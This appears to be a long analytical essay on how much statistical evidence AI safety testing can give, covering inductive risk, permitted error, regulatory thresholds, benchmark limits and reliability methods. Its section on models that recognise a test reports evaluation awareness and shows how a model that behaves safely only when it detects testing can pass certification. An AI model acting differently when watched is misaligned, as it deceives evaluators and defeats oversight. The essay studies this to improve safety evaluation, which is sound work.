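Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued from three premises that scientists can't handle inductive risk, the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis, without ethics:

1. Scientists, as part of their work, accept or reject hypotheses.
2. Evidence never completely verifies a hypothesis, so accepting one means deciding that the evidence is strong enough.
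3. How strong it must be depends on how bad, ethically, a mistake would be.

Scientists therefore make value judgements as part of their work. Rudner's example was that we should want more evidence that a drug doesn't contain a lethal dose of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles is sound. He also wondered how sure the Manhattan Project's physicists had been that the first atomic explosion wouldn't start an uncontrollable chain reaction, and whether anyone had asked how sure they needed to be.

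People had already pointed out that scientists use values to choose their research topics, but critics could reply that this happens before the science starts. Rudner's argument is harder to dismiss because nobody can use a significance test to accept or reject a hypothesis until someone has chosen a level. In a safety test, the third premise can be put in numbers. If safe and unsafe models are equally common, the 1/L limit on δ means that a tester who thinks 10 percent is the best level treats a false certification as at most ten times as bad as a false refusal.

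Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, agreed that acceptance requires value judgements, and concluded that scientists shouldn't accept hypotheses at all. Suppose tests make it very probable that a batch of polio vaccine contains no active virus. That may be good enough for a vet who wants to inoculate monkeys but not for a doctor who wants to inoculate children, so no single decision to accept or reject the hypothesis would suit both. Jeffrey thought scientists should report the probability and let the vet and the doctor make their own decisions.

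Rudner had anticipated this reply. He said that a scientist who reports a probability of 99 percent is accepting the hypothesis that the probability is 99 percent. Jeffrey answered that scientists shouldn't accept that hypothesis either, but he considered this one of the strongest objections to his view. He also admitted that physics books list Maxwell's equations as laws without giving a probability for them.

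Isaac Levi took a middle position in 1960, and Audi (1982) largely defends it in *On the Moral Neutrality of Scientific Acceptance*. Levi thought that scientists do accept hypotheses, but that accepting one doesn't commit them to acting on it for any particular purpose. In Audi's version of the drug example, a scientist accepts that the drug isn't toxic but opposes its general use until there are more tests. Levi also held that scientists who have committed to shared rules of inference don't need to make further value judgements when they apply them. A 5 percent level that everyone used would be such a rule.

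This works better for a journal article than for a safety certificate, because if a model goes on sale as soon as it passes the test, accepting that it is safe and acting on that belief are the same step.

Heather Douglas extended the argument in 2000 to choices that scientists make before they test any hypothesis. One of her examples was dioxin research, in which pathologists looked at the same slides of rat livers and disagreed about which ones showed tumours. The losses matter in classifying a doubtful slide too, because calling it cancerous risks a false alarm and calling it healthy risks missing a danger.

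Many philosophers now accept that values have some role in these decisions. Stamenkovic (2023) argues that scientists should still minimize that role when they accept or reject claims, partly to respect the autonomy of the people who use the results.

### Reporting a pass or a probability

Suppose an evaluator reports only that a model passed a test with 1,000 runs, a 1 percent harm limit and a δ of 5 percent. A buyer can't tell from this how many harms the model produced, which could be anything from zero to four. If the two reference models have harm rates of 1 and 0.2 percent and are equally likely beforehand, the probability that the model is unsafe is about 1 in 3,000 after no harms and 1 in 6 after four.

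A second evaluator follows Jeffrey and reports two harms, which puts the probability at about 0.8 percent. A game studio with a loss ratio of 20 can use the model, while a hospital with a loss ratio of 500 should refuse it, and the evaluator doesn't need to know either ratio.

An evaluator who doesn't want to choose a prior can report upper bounds on the harm rate at several confidence levels. For two harms in 1,000 runs, the bound is about 0.6 percent at 95 percent confidence, 0.8 percent at 99 percent and 1.1 percent at 99.9 percent. If the evaluator published only one of these, they would be choosing the confidence level for every reader, which is Rudner's problem again. With all three, a reader who needs 99.9 percent confidence can see that the model doesn't meet the 1 percent limit at that level.

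Neither report avoids Douglas's problem. Suppose four more of the 1,000 outputs were borderline, such as medical advice that would be dangerous only for a few patients. If the evaluator counts them as harms, the count rises from two to six, the model fails, and the probability that it is unsafe rises from 0.8 percent to 84 percent. The evaluator can report both counts, as Manski recommends in general. He argues that results based on weak assumptions can win wide agreement, but that scientists feel pressure to give a single confident answer because the public rewards simple recommendations.

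Manski also quotes the economist Paul Samuelson, who in 1947 thought economists could work out the consequences of a value judgement whether or not they shared it. If certification worked this way, a public body would state the losses and the evaluator would work out what they imply for the test. The evaluator would still have to judge some borderline outputs, since no public body can rule on all of them, but it could publish its labelling rules for others to challenge.

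### Ways to fix a tolerable risk

A public body could set the losses directly and minimise expected loss. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) looked at how other industries decide what risk to accept, and found that few regulators do this systematically. Shipping regulators are an exception. They worked out from aviation how much benefit, measured by company revenue, society seems to require for each expected death, and applied the same ratio to ships. This method would be less suitable for AI, because revenue leaves out many benefits, such as scientific discoveries.

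Most regulators instead set fixed limits, often by copying those of another industry. In British nuclear regulation, a yearly risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. Many regulators elsewhere also use 1 in a million for the risk to an individual. They agree much less about large accidents. For an accident that kills 1,000 people, a British rule for transporting dangerous substances allows a yearly probability of 1 in a million, while a Swiss rule for fixed installations and tunnels allows 1 in 100 billion.

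The limit also depends on how finely the regulator divides up the risks. American space regulators once set a limit of 30 in a million for each of three dangers from a rocket launch, and later replaced these with a single limit of 100 in a million, which hardly changed the total. But a regulator who gave each of ten AI harms the limit meant for all ten combined would permit up to ten times the intended risk.

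A fixed limit on harm can imply a permitted error, δ. Suppose society tolerates a 1 in a million yearly chance of some disaster, an unsafe model would have a 1 percent yearly chance of causing it, and a safe model would never cause it. The probability that a released model is unsafe must then be at most 1 in 10,000. If half of submitted models are unsafe and the test has 80 percent power, δ can be at most about 0.008 percent. The hard part is estimating the 1 percent, which can't be found by counting harmful outputs.

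A third approach requires operators to make a risk *as low as reasonably practicable*, or ALARP. It comes from a British law of 1974 and usually applies between two fixed limits. The activity can't go ahead if its risk is above the upper limit, and the operator needn't reduce the risk further if it is below the lower one. Between the two limits, the operator must keep reducing the risk until the cost of doing more would be "grossly disproportionate" to the benefit.

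ALARP can demand more testing than minimising expected cost does. In the earlier example with a loss ratio of 100, a fourth batch of 1,000 runs would have cost twice what it was worth, so the tester stopped after three. Under ALARP, the tester would run the fourth batch, because a cost of twice the benefit is hardly a gross disproportion. A fifth would cost at least ten times what it was worth, so the case for stopping before it is much stronger.

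Engineers can apply the same principle to a complex model. They weigh the *model risk*, which is the expected harm from the model's wrong or unhelpful outputs, against the benefits of using it and the risks of what people do now. If the model looks for flaws in X-ray images of welds, they compare it with existing inspection, which also misses some flaws. They can then use the value of information to decide whether to collect more data. An imperfect model can therefore be acceptable, but its developer has to show why further improvements would cost too much.

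Critics call ALARP vague and say it makes people too cautious and discourages innovation. The vagueness is a problem for a tester, because "grossly" could mean three times or a hundred times. A regulator could fix this by publishing the factor, which would be the kind of public judgement about losses that Rudner wanted.

### Risk thresholds and capability thresholds

Koessler and colleagues distinguish two kinds of limit for AI. A *risk threshold* limits the probability and severity of harm. For example, a model must not raise the probability that criminals cause a given amount of economic damage by more than some number of percentage points. A *capability threshold* requires a developer to add safeguards once a model can do a specified thing, such as give useful instructions for making a biological weapon.

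They give several reasons for using risk thresholds. Risk thresholds deal directly with the harm that society cares about, while a capability is only a rough guide to it. They allow the same standard for cyberattacks and biological weapons, so that companies don't spend heavily on one danger and neglect a worse one. Companies that set thresholds in advance can't look at a risk estimate and then decide that it is acceptable. Risk thresholds also leave companies free to find cheaper or better safeguards.

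The main argument against risk thresholds is that nobody can estimate the risks reliably. There are few past incidents, and the relevant knowledge is divided between companies, which know what their models can do, and governments, which have intelligence about who might misuse them. A threshold also gives companies a reason to produce low estimates. And choosing a threshold means deciding how much to value a life or a future generation, although companies already do this implicitly whenever they release a model.

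Koessler and colleagues recommend using risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, then basing decisions mainly on the capability thresholds. A company would first choose a tolerable risk, then trace the steps by which a model could lead to harm, and then work out which capability would make the risk too high. This is sensible while risk estimates are poor, but it still requires a choice of δ, because a test can wrongly find that a model lacks a dangerous capability and someone has to decide how often that is acceptable.

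In 2024 they found no company with clear limits on the probability and severity of the harm it would accept. They thought companies mostly asked whether a capability could cause a disaster, without asking how probable that was. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published capability thresholds rather than limits on harm. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) reports that the 2025 versions of the three companies' frameworks also rely on capability thresholds. These thresholds specify neither a limit on harm nor a permitted error.

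In the survey, researchers at Oxford, the OECD and elsewhere asked 166 experts in autumn 2024 to rate, from −2 to 2, how much they agreed with statements about thresholds. The experts mostly wanted several groups to set the thresholds together.

| Who should set thresholds | Average agreement |
|---|---|
| AI companies alone | −1.43 |
| AI companies alone for now, governments later | −1.03 |
| Governments alone | −0.42 |
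| Governments and AI companies together | −0.03 |
| Panels that also include academics, civil society and affected people | 1.08 |

The experts agreed that risk thresholds should inform decisions about release (1.22), and supported something like ALARP for risks between the acceptable and the unacceptable (0.90). But their average rating on whether a model that exceeds a risk threshold should automatically be barred from release was exactly zero. Schuett and colleagues caution that the survey had no question on whether thresholds were a good idea, so support for them may be weaker than it appears.

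Some participants worried that the public lacks the technical knowledge to contribute. That is a good reason not to ask the public to estimate a model's harm rate, but people don't need to understand a model to say how bad it would be if the model helped someone poison a city.

### The EU Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on providers of the most advanced general-purpose models, and a voluntary Code of Practice gives them one way to comply. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* of the Code, written by independent experts, requires providers who sign it to define *systemic risk tiers* for dangers such as biological weapons and loss of human control. The tiers must be measurable and based on capabilities, and at least one must be higher than the model has reached. Providers can also add risk estimates. They must explain why their criteria keep the risk acceptable,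 and can go ahead with a model only if it meets those criteria.

The Code doesn't give a number for acceptable risk or for permitted error. Providers may express a risk as a word, such as "moderate" or "critical", and the Code's example of a numerical estimate uses a placeholder, "X-Y%". The glossary lists measuring statistical significance and power among the ways to show that an evaluation is sound, but doesn't set a level for either.

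So providers choose their own risk tolerance. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, points out that they must at least choose it in advance. This is also standard practice elsewhere. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) describes a risk management process in which organisations set their criteria at the planning stage, before they analyse the risk. But a provider can still choose a lenient standard at the start.

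The Code also requires a *safety margin* for what the assessment may have missed. Testers may not have drawn out everything the model can do, the model may improve later, or users may get around its safeguards. A provider that thinks its test reveals only half of the harm that real users would cause could test for a limit of 0.5 percent instead of 1 percent. At a δ of 5 percent, that takes 598 clean runs instead of 299. The Code requires only that the margin be appropriate, so another provider could assume that its test reveals 90 percent of the harm and do far less testing.

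The Code does require providers to send the EU's AI Office a report that justifies the decision to go ahead, describes the safety margins, and lists foreseeable conditions under which the justification would fail. An official who reads several of these reports can compare the providers' standards and ask the most lenient provider for its reasons.

### The burden of proof

The null hypothesis is "dangerous" under a rule that requires safeguards unless tests rule out a danger, and "safe" under a rule that requires them only once tests have shown a danger. Even at the same 5 percent level, the two rules can lead to very different treatment of the same model.

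With 1,000 runs and a harm limit of 1 percent, the first rule lets a model go without safeguards if it produces at most four harms. The second requires safeguards only if there are 16 or more. Between five and 15 harms, the test can't show at this confidence level whether the harm rate is above or below the limit, so the decision depends entirely on which side has the burden of proof. A model with a harm rate of 1.5 percent would go without safeguards in fewer than one in a thousand tests under the first rule, and in more than half under the second.

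Anthropic applied the first kind of rule when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Its policy required stronger safeguards, called ASL-3, for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic said at the release that it hadn't determined whether the model had crossed this threshold, but had added the safeguards because it could no longer clearly rule that out, as it had for earlier models.

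This choice makes sense if unnecessary safeguards cause a much smaller loss than a missed danger. Here, a false alarm meant extra security and some blocked requests, but the model still went on sale. If the only option had been to withhold the model, a false alarm would have caused a far greater loss, and the case for acting on weak evidence of danger would have been weaker. The decision also left open whether the safeguards were good enough, and the same choice of null hypothesis applies to that question.

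"Clearly rule out" has no number attached either. One evaluator might rule out a danger at 5 percent and another only at 0.1 percent, and both could say they had followed the policy.

The EU Code puts the burden on the provider before release to justify its claim that the risks are acceptable. It also endorses the precautionary principle for risks that science can't yet fully assess. After release, the burden partly shifts. Providers must update their report if they have reasonable grounds to believe that something has seriously undermined the justification, so someone first has to find those grounds. For its most capable models, a provider must generally also send an update every six months, which makes it less likely that a danger goes unnoticed because nobody was looking for it.

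### Conflicts of interest

Even an honest company has a reason to set its own loss ratio too low. Suppose a false certification does 100 times as much damage as a false refusal, but the company would pay for only a tenth of that damage and would bear the full cost of a refusal. Its loss ratio is then 10. In the earlier example with 1,000 runs, it would allow up to three harms, while the public would want at most two. This raises δ from 0.27 percent to 1 percent.

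One of the statements the surveyed experts agreed with most strongly was that conflicts of interest can affect how thresholds are set (1.54). They agreed nearly as strongly that companies may play down risks to stay within the limits (1.44). Private-sector participants were less keen than the others on having companies notify an independent public body when a model exceeds a capability threshold, with an average of 0.5 compared with 1.33.

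Koessler and colleagues suggest that regulators check companies' risk estimates, or have different people estimate different steps. For a biological attack, one assessor might estimate the chance that the attackers get the ingredients and another the chance that they manage to release the weapon. This makes it harder for any one assessor to aim for a convenient total. But the estimates are multiplied together, so if each of five assessors gives a figure 20 percent too low, the combined estimate is 67 percent too low. Separating the steps therefore works best when the assessors don't all depend on the same company.

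Under the Code, the executive who monitors risk can't also be responsible for research or products. Independent evaluators can't depend on the provider financially, and the provider can't retaliate against those who follow the Code's conditions for responsible testing or normally delay publication of their findings for more than 30 business days. These rules make it harder to hide a bad result. But the provider still picks the evaluators, using criteria it writes, and decides how much risk they should test for. Even a completely independent evaluator can only report whether the model met the provider's standard, unless the evaluator also publishes the counts.

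## How small a probability testing can support

A test may be unable to support a harm limit or a permitted error as small as one in a billion, even though a regulator can set one as easily as a limit of 5 percent. Aviation engineers argued about this problem long before anyone tested AI models.

### One failure in a billion flight hours

Rushby (2009), in *Software Verification and System Assurance*, explains where aviation's limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours comes from. Regulators want these failures to be so rare that nobody expects one during the working life of an aircraft type. A fleet of 100 aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year for 33 years flies about 10 million hours. If an aircraft has 100 ways to fail catastrophically, each must happen no more than about once in a billion hours.

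By the rule of three, 95 percent confidence in that rate requires about 3 billion hours without a failure, or 340,000 years for one machine. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli used a stricter target, a one in a billion chance of failure on a ten-hour flight. They calculated the average wait for the first failure of a system that only just met this target.

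| Copies on test | Average wait for the first failure |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.14 million years |
| 10 | 114,000 years |
| 100 | 11,400 years |
| 10,000 | 114 years |

Testing faster than real time helps if the system rarely has to act. If it receives one input a month and testers can try an input in a tenth of a second, the time needed to test a single copy falls to 16 days. A flight control system receives ten or more inputs a second, so this saves no time. AI models are closer to the easy case, because a developer can run thousands of copies at once. But supporting a limit of one harm per billion uses still takes about 3 billion runs without harm.

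Programmers fix the bugs that testing finds, so Butler and Finelli also considered extrapolating from the falling failure rate. In one program, the chance of failure per input fell from 98 percent after the first fix to 0.08 percent after the sixth. If that trend continued, programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years. A developer who patches harmful answers one at a time has the same problem, because rarer failures take longer to find.

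Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion after considering long tests, bug-fixing records, backup systems and good engineering practice. Combining these supported stronger claims, but the claims often still fell short of ultrahigh dependability by several orders of magnitude.

Littlewood and Strigini (2011), looking back in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, thought this still held, although faster computers had made much longer simulated tests possible. With so many runs, the main doubts were whether the test setup was realistic and whether the program that checked the results was correct. They also denied having set a fixed numerical limit, because what testers can show depends on the system and the evidence. According to Rushby, random testing can in practice show failure rates down to about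 1 in 10,000.

Some engineers think nobody should put probabilities on software failures. Others cited the 1993 argument to defend the existing aviation rules, which require careful development instead of a measured failure rate. Littlewood and Strigini reply that disagreeing about which development practices are safer already means disagreeing about how often failures will happen.

### The boundary for AI benchmarks

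Rare harms matter for AI because people use the models so often. At a million queries a day, a harm rate of one in a million produces about one harmful output daily.

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* calculates the harm rate below which a clean record is weak evidence of safety. Suppose a tester can do at most 100,000 independent runs, and wants a clean record to at least halve the odds that the model is unsafe. As before, an unsafe model has harm rate p and an acceptable one has half that rate, so 100,000 clean runs multiply the odds by about exp(−50,000p). The odds halve when p is ln(2)/50,000, or about 1.4 in 100,000, and fall by less than half at any lower rate.

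Halving the odds is a weak standard. To cut them a hundredfold with the same number of runs, p would have to be at least 9 in 100,000. But the limit of 100,000 runs is an assumption about budgets. With 10 million runs, the smallest p at which testing can halve the odds falls to 1.4 in 10 million. The result therefore shows how many runs it takes to test for rarer harms, and a developer with cheap automated runs may be able to afford them.

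Current benchmarks are far smaller than that. A clean record on the 520 prompts of AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, gives a 95 percent upper bound of 0.57 percent on the harm rate, or 1 in 174. The largest of the eight suites in the audit, with 2,100 prompts, gives a bound of 1 in 701. A model that does harm once in 10,000 uses has a 95 percent chance of a clean record on AdvBench. At that rate, a clean record lowers the odds that the model is unsafe by less than 3 percent, while a single harmful output nearly doubles them.

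The audit compares the suites only by size, and they don't all measure harm. One of them, XSTest, checks whether a model refuses harmless requests, so a perfect score on it is no evidence that the model refuses harmful ones.

### Correlated prompts

These bounds assume independent runs, and prompts written from the same template count for less, as noted earlier. The usual correction divides the number of prompts by the *design effect*,

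1 + (m − 1)ρ,

where m is the number of prompts per template and ρ (rho) is the correlation between responses to prompts from the same template. With ten prompts per template and a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 1.9, so 520 prompts are worth about 274 independent ones.

This correction is only approximate for a count of rare harms. A *beta-binomial* model, which lets the harm rate vary from template to template, is more accurate. Suppose a test has 300 prompts from 12 templates, again with a correlation of 0.1. A model exactly at a 1 percent harm limit would then have a clean record about 23 percent of the time, compared with 5 percent if the prompts were independent. With 3,000 prompts from the same 12 templates, the chance would still be 2.5 percent, compared with about 1 in 12 trillion if they were independent. Very small values of δ are therefore especially sensitive to correlation,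 and adding templates helps far more than adding paraphrases.

Published results often leave out what a reader needs to make this correction. In Anthropic's report on its Claude 2 model, 4 of 328 prompts led to a response worse than a fixed refusal. The testers sampled five responses to each prompt, but the report doesn't give the total number of bad responses, so readers can't work out how often a user would get one.

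Sampling each prompt only once or twice can also hide rare harms. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested five small open models on the 313 StrongREJECT queries. Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6 percent of the queries harmfully on a single try, but gave at least one harmful answer to 74 percent of them over 10,000 tries at each query.

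### Prompts that differ from real use

A test can put an upper bound on the harm rate only for the kind of use it samples. Suppose 2 percent of real conversations are in a language that the test leaves out, and the model does harm in a tenth of those. Its overall harm rate is then at least 0.2 percent, even if it has a clean record on a billion prompts in other languages. If nobody knows anything about the missing 2 percent, the upper bound on the overall harm rate can't be below 2 percent. A bound of one in a million would need a test that leaves out less than a millionth of real use, or some other reason to trust the model in the use that the test leaves out.

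*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* compares the AdvBench and HarmBench benchmarks with 9,089 real chatbot queries. The benchmark prompts were about three times as similar to one another as to the real queries. This is weaker evidence against the benchmarks than it sounds, because the real queries came from ordinary users, while the benchmarks imitate attackers. Comparing the benchmarks with real attacks would be more useful, but there seems to be no large public collection of those.

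Angell and colleagues found that small, innocent rewordings of a query can change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude.

### Models that recognise a test

A model may also behave differently because it recognises the test. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute asked two Anthropic models, after an interaction, whether it had been an evaluation. Claude Opus 4.5 identified 12.5 percent of evaluations and Claude Opus 4.6 identified 45.5 percent. The rate of unprompted mentions of being tested fell from 11 percent for Opus 4.5 to 2.3 percent for Opus 4.6, so those mentions alone would have suggested that awareness was falling.

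Models that mention being tested often behave more safely, but the effect varies between models, and a model can recognise a test without changing its behaviour. Suppose a model does harm in 1 percent of real uses, recognises 45.5 percent of test runs as tests, and never does harm in those runs. Its harm rate in the test is then about 0.55 percent, so it passes the 299-run test for a 1 percent limit about 20 percent of the time instead of 5 percent. If it recognises every run as a test, it always passes, however many runs of the same kind are added.

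### The floor set by doubt

Nobody can be certain that a test avoids all these problems. Let a be the chance that its assumptions fail, and b the chance that an unsafe model passes when they do. The total chance that an unsafe model passes is then

(1 − a)δ + ab.

In the table, the assumptions have a 1 percent chance of failing, half of unsafe models would pass if they fail, and the harm limit is 1 percent.

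| Stated δ | Clean runs needed | Total chance that an unsafe model passes |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 299 | 5.45% |
| 1% | 459 | 1.49% |
| 0.1% | 688 | 0.60% |
| One in a billion | 2,062 | 0.50% |

Lowering δ from 0.1 percent to one in a billion takes three times as many runs and hardly changes the sum of a and δ. The tester would do better to spend the money on checking the prompts or the judge. Someone deciding whether to release a model has to allow for both a and δ, though a strict frequentist might object to adding them because a is a degree of belief and δ is a long-run error rate.

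Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, make the same argument about scientific estimates of disasters. If a report gives the chance of a catastrophe as one in a billion, that figure holds only if the report's argument is sound. Suppose the argument has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and the chance of catastrophe if it is flawed is also one in a thousand. The overall chance is then just over one in a million, about a thousand times the reported figure.

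Their evidence suggests that one in a thousand is optimistic. They cite an estimate that journals would retract 0.1 to 1 percent of papers if every paper received as much scrutiny as those in leading journals, and many flawed papers are never retracted. Hospital staff, who have every reason to be careful, get 1 to 2 percent of drug doses wrong. The safety case for one particle collider relied on an argument of about 30 steps, and the collider ran for five years before anyone noticed a flaw in the argument.

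Ord and colleagues argue that when a flawed argument puts a risk at one in a billion, the true figure could be much higher but hardly any lower. They agree that, in general, a flawed argument could just as easily overestimate a risk as underestimate it. They also accept that some tiny probabilities are reliable, such as the chance of winning a lottery, where people understand how the draw works, but nobody understands a large AI model that well.

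Another objection is that the doubt never disappears, so no safety case could be good enough. Ord and colleagues reply that a second, independent argument reduces it. If two tests each have a 1 percent chance of resting on bad assumptions, for unrelated reasons, the chance that both do is 1 in 10,000.

But independence is hard to establish. Engineers once hoped to build very reliable systems by having separate teams write the same program and using the majority output. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment with 27 such programs and a million inputs, in which the programs failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Two AI tests that use the same automated judge, or prompts from the same source, may also fail together. Butler and Finelli also say that more testing can't show whether very rare failures are independent. If two versions failed together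 once in 10 million hours, testers could run them for 100 years and probably never see a joint failure.

### Getting more from each run

Feng and colleagues' correction, described earlier, partly solves the problem of an imperfect judge. It keeps false certifications within δ, but it works poorly when harms are rare. Suppose the tester uses 1,000 harmless outputs, labelled by people, to estimate the 5 percent false-alarm rate of the judge in the earlier example. With a 1 percent harm limit and a δ of 5 percent, a model that never does harm would pass only about a third of the time, however many outputs the judge marked, because the uncertainty about the judge's false-alarm rate is too large compared with the limit. People could certify the same model directly by labelling 299 outputs.

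A better use of this judge is to have people check only the outputs it flags. Because the judge catches 90 percent of harms, the tester needs 332 runs with no confirmed harm, and people would check about 17 outputs. This method still fails if the judge misses a whole category of harm.

Testers can also estimate the chance that the next run will reveal a new kind of failure. The *Good–Turing* estimate is the number of kinds seen exactly once, divided by the number of runs. If 20 kinds of failure have each appeared once in 1,000 runs, the estimate is 2 percent. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) builds on this idea to give an upper bound on the chance, which a developer can check after every run, stopping when it is low enough. The method can also correct for differences between test tasks and real ones if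 the tester knows how much more or less often each task appears in real use than in testing.

They tested it on records of real coding-agent sessions, which contained 538 kinds of failure. Getting the bound below 10 percent took about 3,000 sessions on average. When a cheap automated labeller did most of the marking, it took about 8,900 sessions but only 900 trusted labels. A bound of 10 percent is far above one in a million, and it does not distinguish an unseen formatting error from an unseen catastrophe.

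Testers with access to a model's internals can study much rarer outputs. Angell and colleagues use *importance sampling*. They alter the model's internal activity to make harmful answers more common, sample from this unsafe version, and weight each harmful answer by how probable it is under the original model relative to the unsafe version. They could estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) aims at probabilities down to one in a billion by splitting a rare event into stages. If an output must pass six stages, each with a one in ten chance, the tester can estimate each chance from a modest sample and multiply them to get one in a million.

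These methods give estimates without a guarantee. If the original model produces a kind of harm that the unsafe version never does, the samples will miss it. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* gives a guarantee by searching for harmful answers to a prompt and adding up their exact probabilities. The total is a lower bound on the harm rate, so it can prove that a model is over the limit but not that it is under it. All three methods also depend on having the right prompts.

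Skilled red-teamers can also supply more evidence per trial. By the calculation in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, the failed campaign described earlier, with its likelihood ratio of 1/9, provides as much evidence as about 4,400 clean benchmark prompts at a harm rate of 1 in 1,000. The tester has to count the whole campaign as one trial, even if it includes a hundred attempts, because each attempt builds on the last.

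### Adding evidence from design

When testing can't support the required probability, engineers also use evidence about how the system was built. *Conservative Bayesian inference* combines this evidence with test results without requiring a full prior. The assessor states only the beliefs they can defend, then uses the most pessimistic prior consistent with those beliefs. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) gives a general solution to this kind of inference problem.

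Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, show how much a little doubt matters. If an assessor has doubt x that the failure rate is below y, the worst case is that the system fails every time with probability x and otherwise fails at rate y. The chance of failure on the next use is then

x + y − xy,

which is never below x. To claim a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 this way, the assessor would need to be 99.91 percent confident that the rate is below 1 in 10,000.

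Clean runs help quickly, because they rule out a system that always fails. An assessor who is 99 percent confident that the failure rate is below 0.05 percent can claim a failure probability of only 1.05 percent before testing, but 0.057 percent after 50 clean runs. Further clean runs can't bring the claim below 0.05 percent, because the assessor hasn't said how likely lower rates are. They can bring it lower if the assessor also gives some probability, however small, to the system having no faults.

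All this again assumes independent runs. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) drops that assumption and finds that a long clean record can eventually lower an assessor's confidence in a system if that confidence was too low to begin with. Such a record also fits a system whose failures come in clusters and which hasn't reached one yet. The records must be detailed enough too. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) finds that if a self-driving car's error logs don't distinguish missed dangers from false alarms, they can lead to dangerously optimistic claims, even when assessors try to use them cautiously.

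Evidence from design is hard to weigh. Rushby describes aviation guidelines that set 65 objectives for software whose failure would be hazardous and 66 where it would be catastrophic. The corresponding failure rates are roughly one per 10 million hours and one per billion hours, and it isn't clear how one more objective could make software a hundred times more reliable.

Rushby finds such evidence more convincing for a simple monitor that watches a complex system, because engineers may be able to prove that the monitor has no faults. Suppose the complex system fails once in 10,000 uses, which tests can confirm, and the monitor has a 1 in 1,000 chance of containing a fault. Together they fail at most once in 10 million uses. For an AI agent, the monitor might be a few lines of ordinary code that block payments above a fixed amount, but code this simple can't reliably recognise dangerous advice.

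The software protection system at Britain's Sizewell B nuclear reactor was supposed to fail at most once in 10,000 demands, but experts couldn't agree that the evidence supported this. A review of the whole plant found that 1 in 1,000 would be enough, partly because a simpler hardware backup was more reliable than the original plan had assumed. The regulators accepted the weaker requirement, and later tests under realistic conditions supported it with high confidence.

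## Minor and catastrophic harms under each approach

Two invented cases show how much the approaches differ. In case A, the harm is an insulting reply. The harm limit is 1 in 100, and a false certification is three times as bad as a false refusal. In case B, the harm is usable help with a weapon that could kill many thousands of people. The limit is 1 in a million, and a false certification is a million times as bad as a false refusal. In both cases, half of submitted models are unsafe, and the model under test has caused no harm in testing. The unsafe reference model causes harm at exactly the limit, and the acceptable one causes harm half as often.

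The incentive bound also depends on money, so suppose each run costs the developer $1 and a pass is worth $1 billion in both cases. The table gives the shortest clean record that passes under each approach, and the chance (δ) that a model at the limit would produce it.

| Approach | Case A: clean runs | Case A: δ | Case B: clean runs | Case B: δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 percent convention | 299 | 5% | 3.0 million | 5% |
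| 0.5 percent level | 528 | 0.5% | 5.3 million | 0.5% |
| Posterior odds | 219 | 11% | 27.6 million | 1 in a trillion |
| Minimax loss | Refuse every model | 0 | Refuse every model | 0 |
| Minimax regret | 110 | 33% | 13.8 million | 1 in a million |
| Incentive bound | 1,346 | 0.00013% | 5.25 million | 0.5% |
| Report without thresholds | No minimum | – | No minimum | – |

The posterior-odds row also covers the cost-weighted sum of errors and the likelihood-ratio e-value, which give the same figures here.

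The 5 percent convention is slightly too strict for insults and far too lenient for weapons. In both cases, a clean record at that level leaves an 18 percent chance that the model is unsafe. For insults, releasing an unsafe model does three times as much harm as refusing a safe one, so release is justified because three times 18 percent is less than the 82 percent chance that the model is safe. For weapons, the expected harm from release is about 180,000 times the harm from refusing a safe model. The 0.5 percent level reduces the chance that the model is unsafe to 6.6 percent, which is still far too high for weapons, and it makes the test for insults longer than necessary.

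Minimax regret requires half as many runs as the posterior-odds rule, because under minimax regret, releasing models with clean records is better than refusing every model once L × δ is below 1. In case B, a Bayesian would release a model after 13.8 million clean runs only if they had believed before testing that about 1 model in 1,000 was unsafe.

The incentive bound puts the stricter limit on the wrong harm. It requires a much smaller δ for insults than for weapons, because the short test for insults costs the developer so little.

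A report without thresholds would give the same upper bounds on the harm rate for insults and weapons. After 1,000 clean runs, these are 0.30 percent at 95 percent confidence and 0.69 percent at 99.9 percent. Both are below the acceptable rate for insults, but even the lower one is 3,000 times the acceptable rate for weapons. The reporting template in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* also includes the loss ratio and prior odds behind any threshold. If a benchmark may be unable to certify that a harm is rare enough, the laboratory should say so and name the other evidence it relies on.

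### Rarity and stakes

Swapping the loss ratios shows which of the two differences makes case B so expensive to test. These figures use the posterior-odds rule.

| Harm limit | L = 3 | L = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 219 | 2,743 |
| 1 in a million | 2.2 million | 27.6 million |

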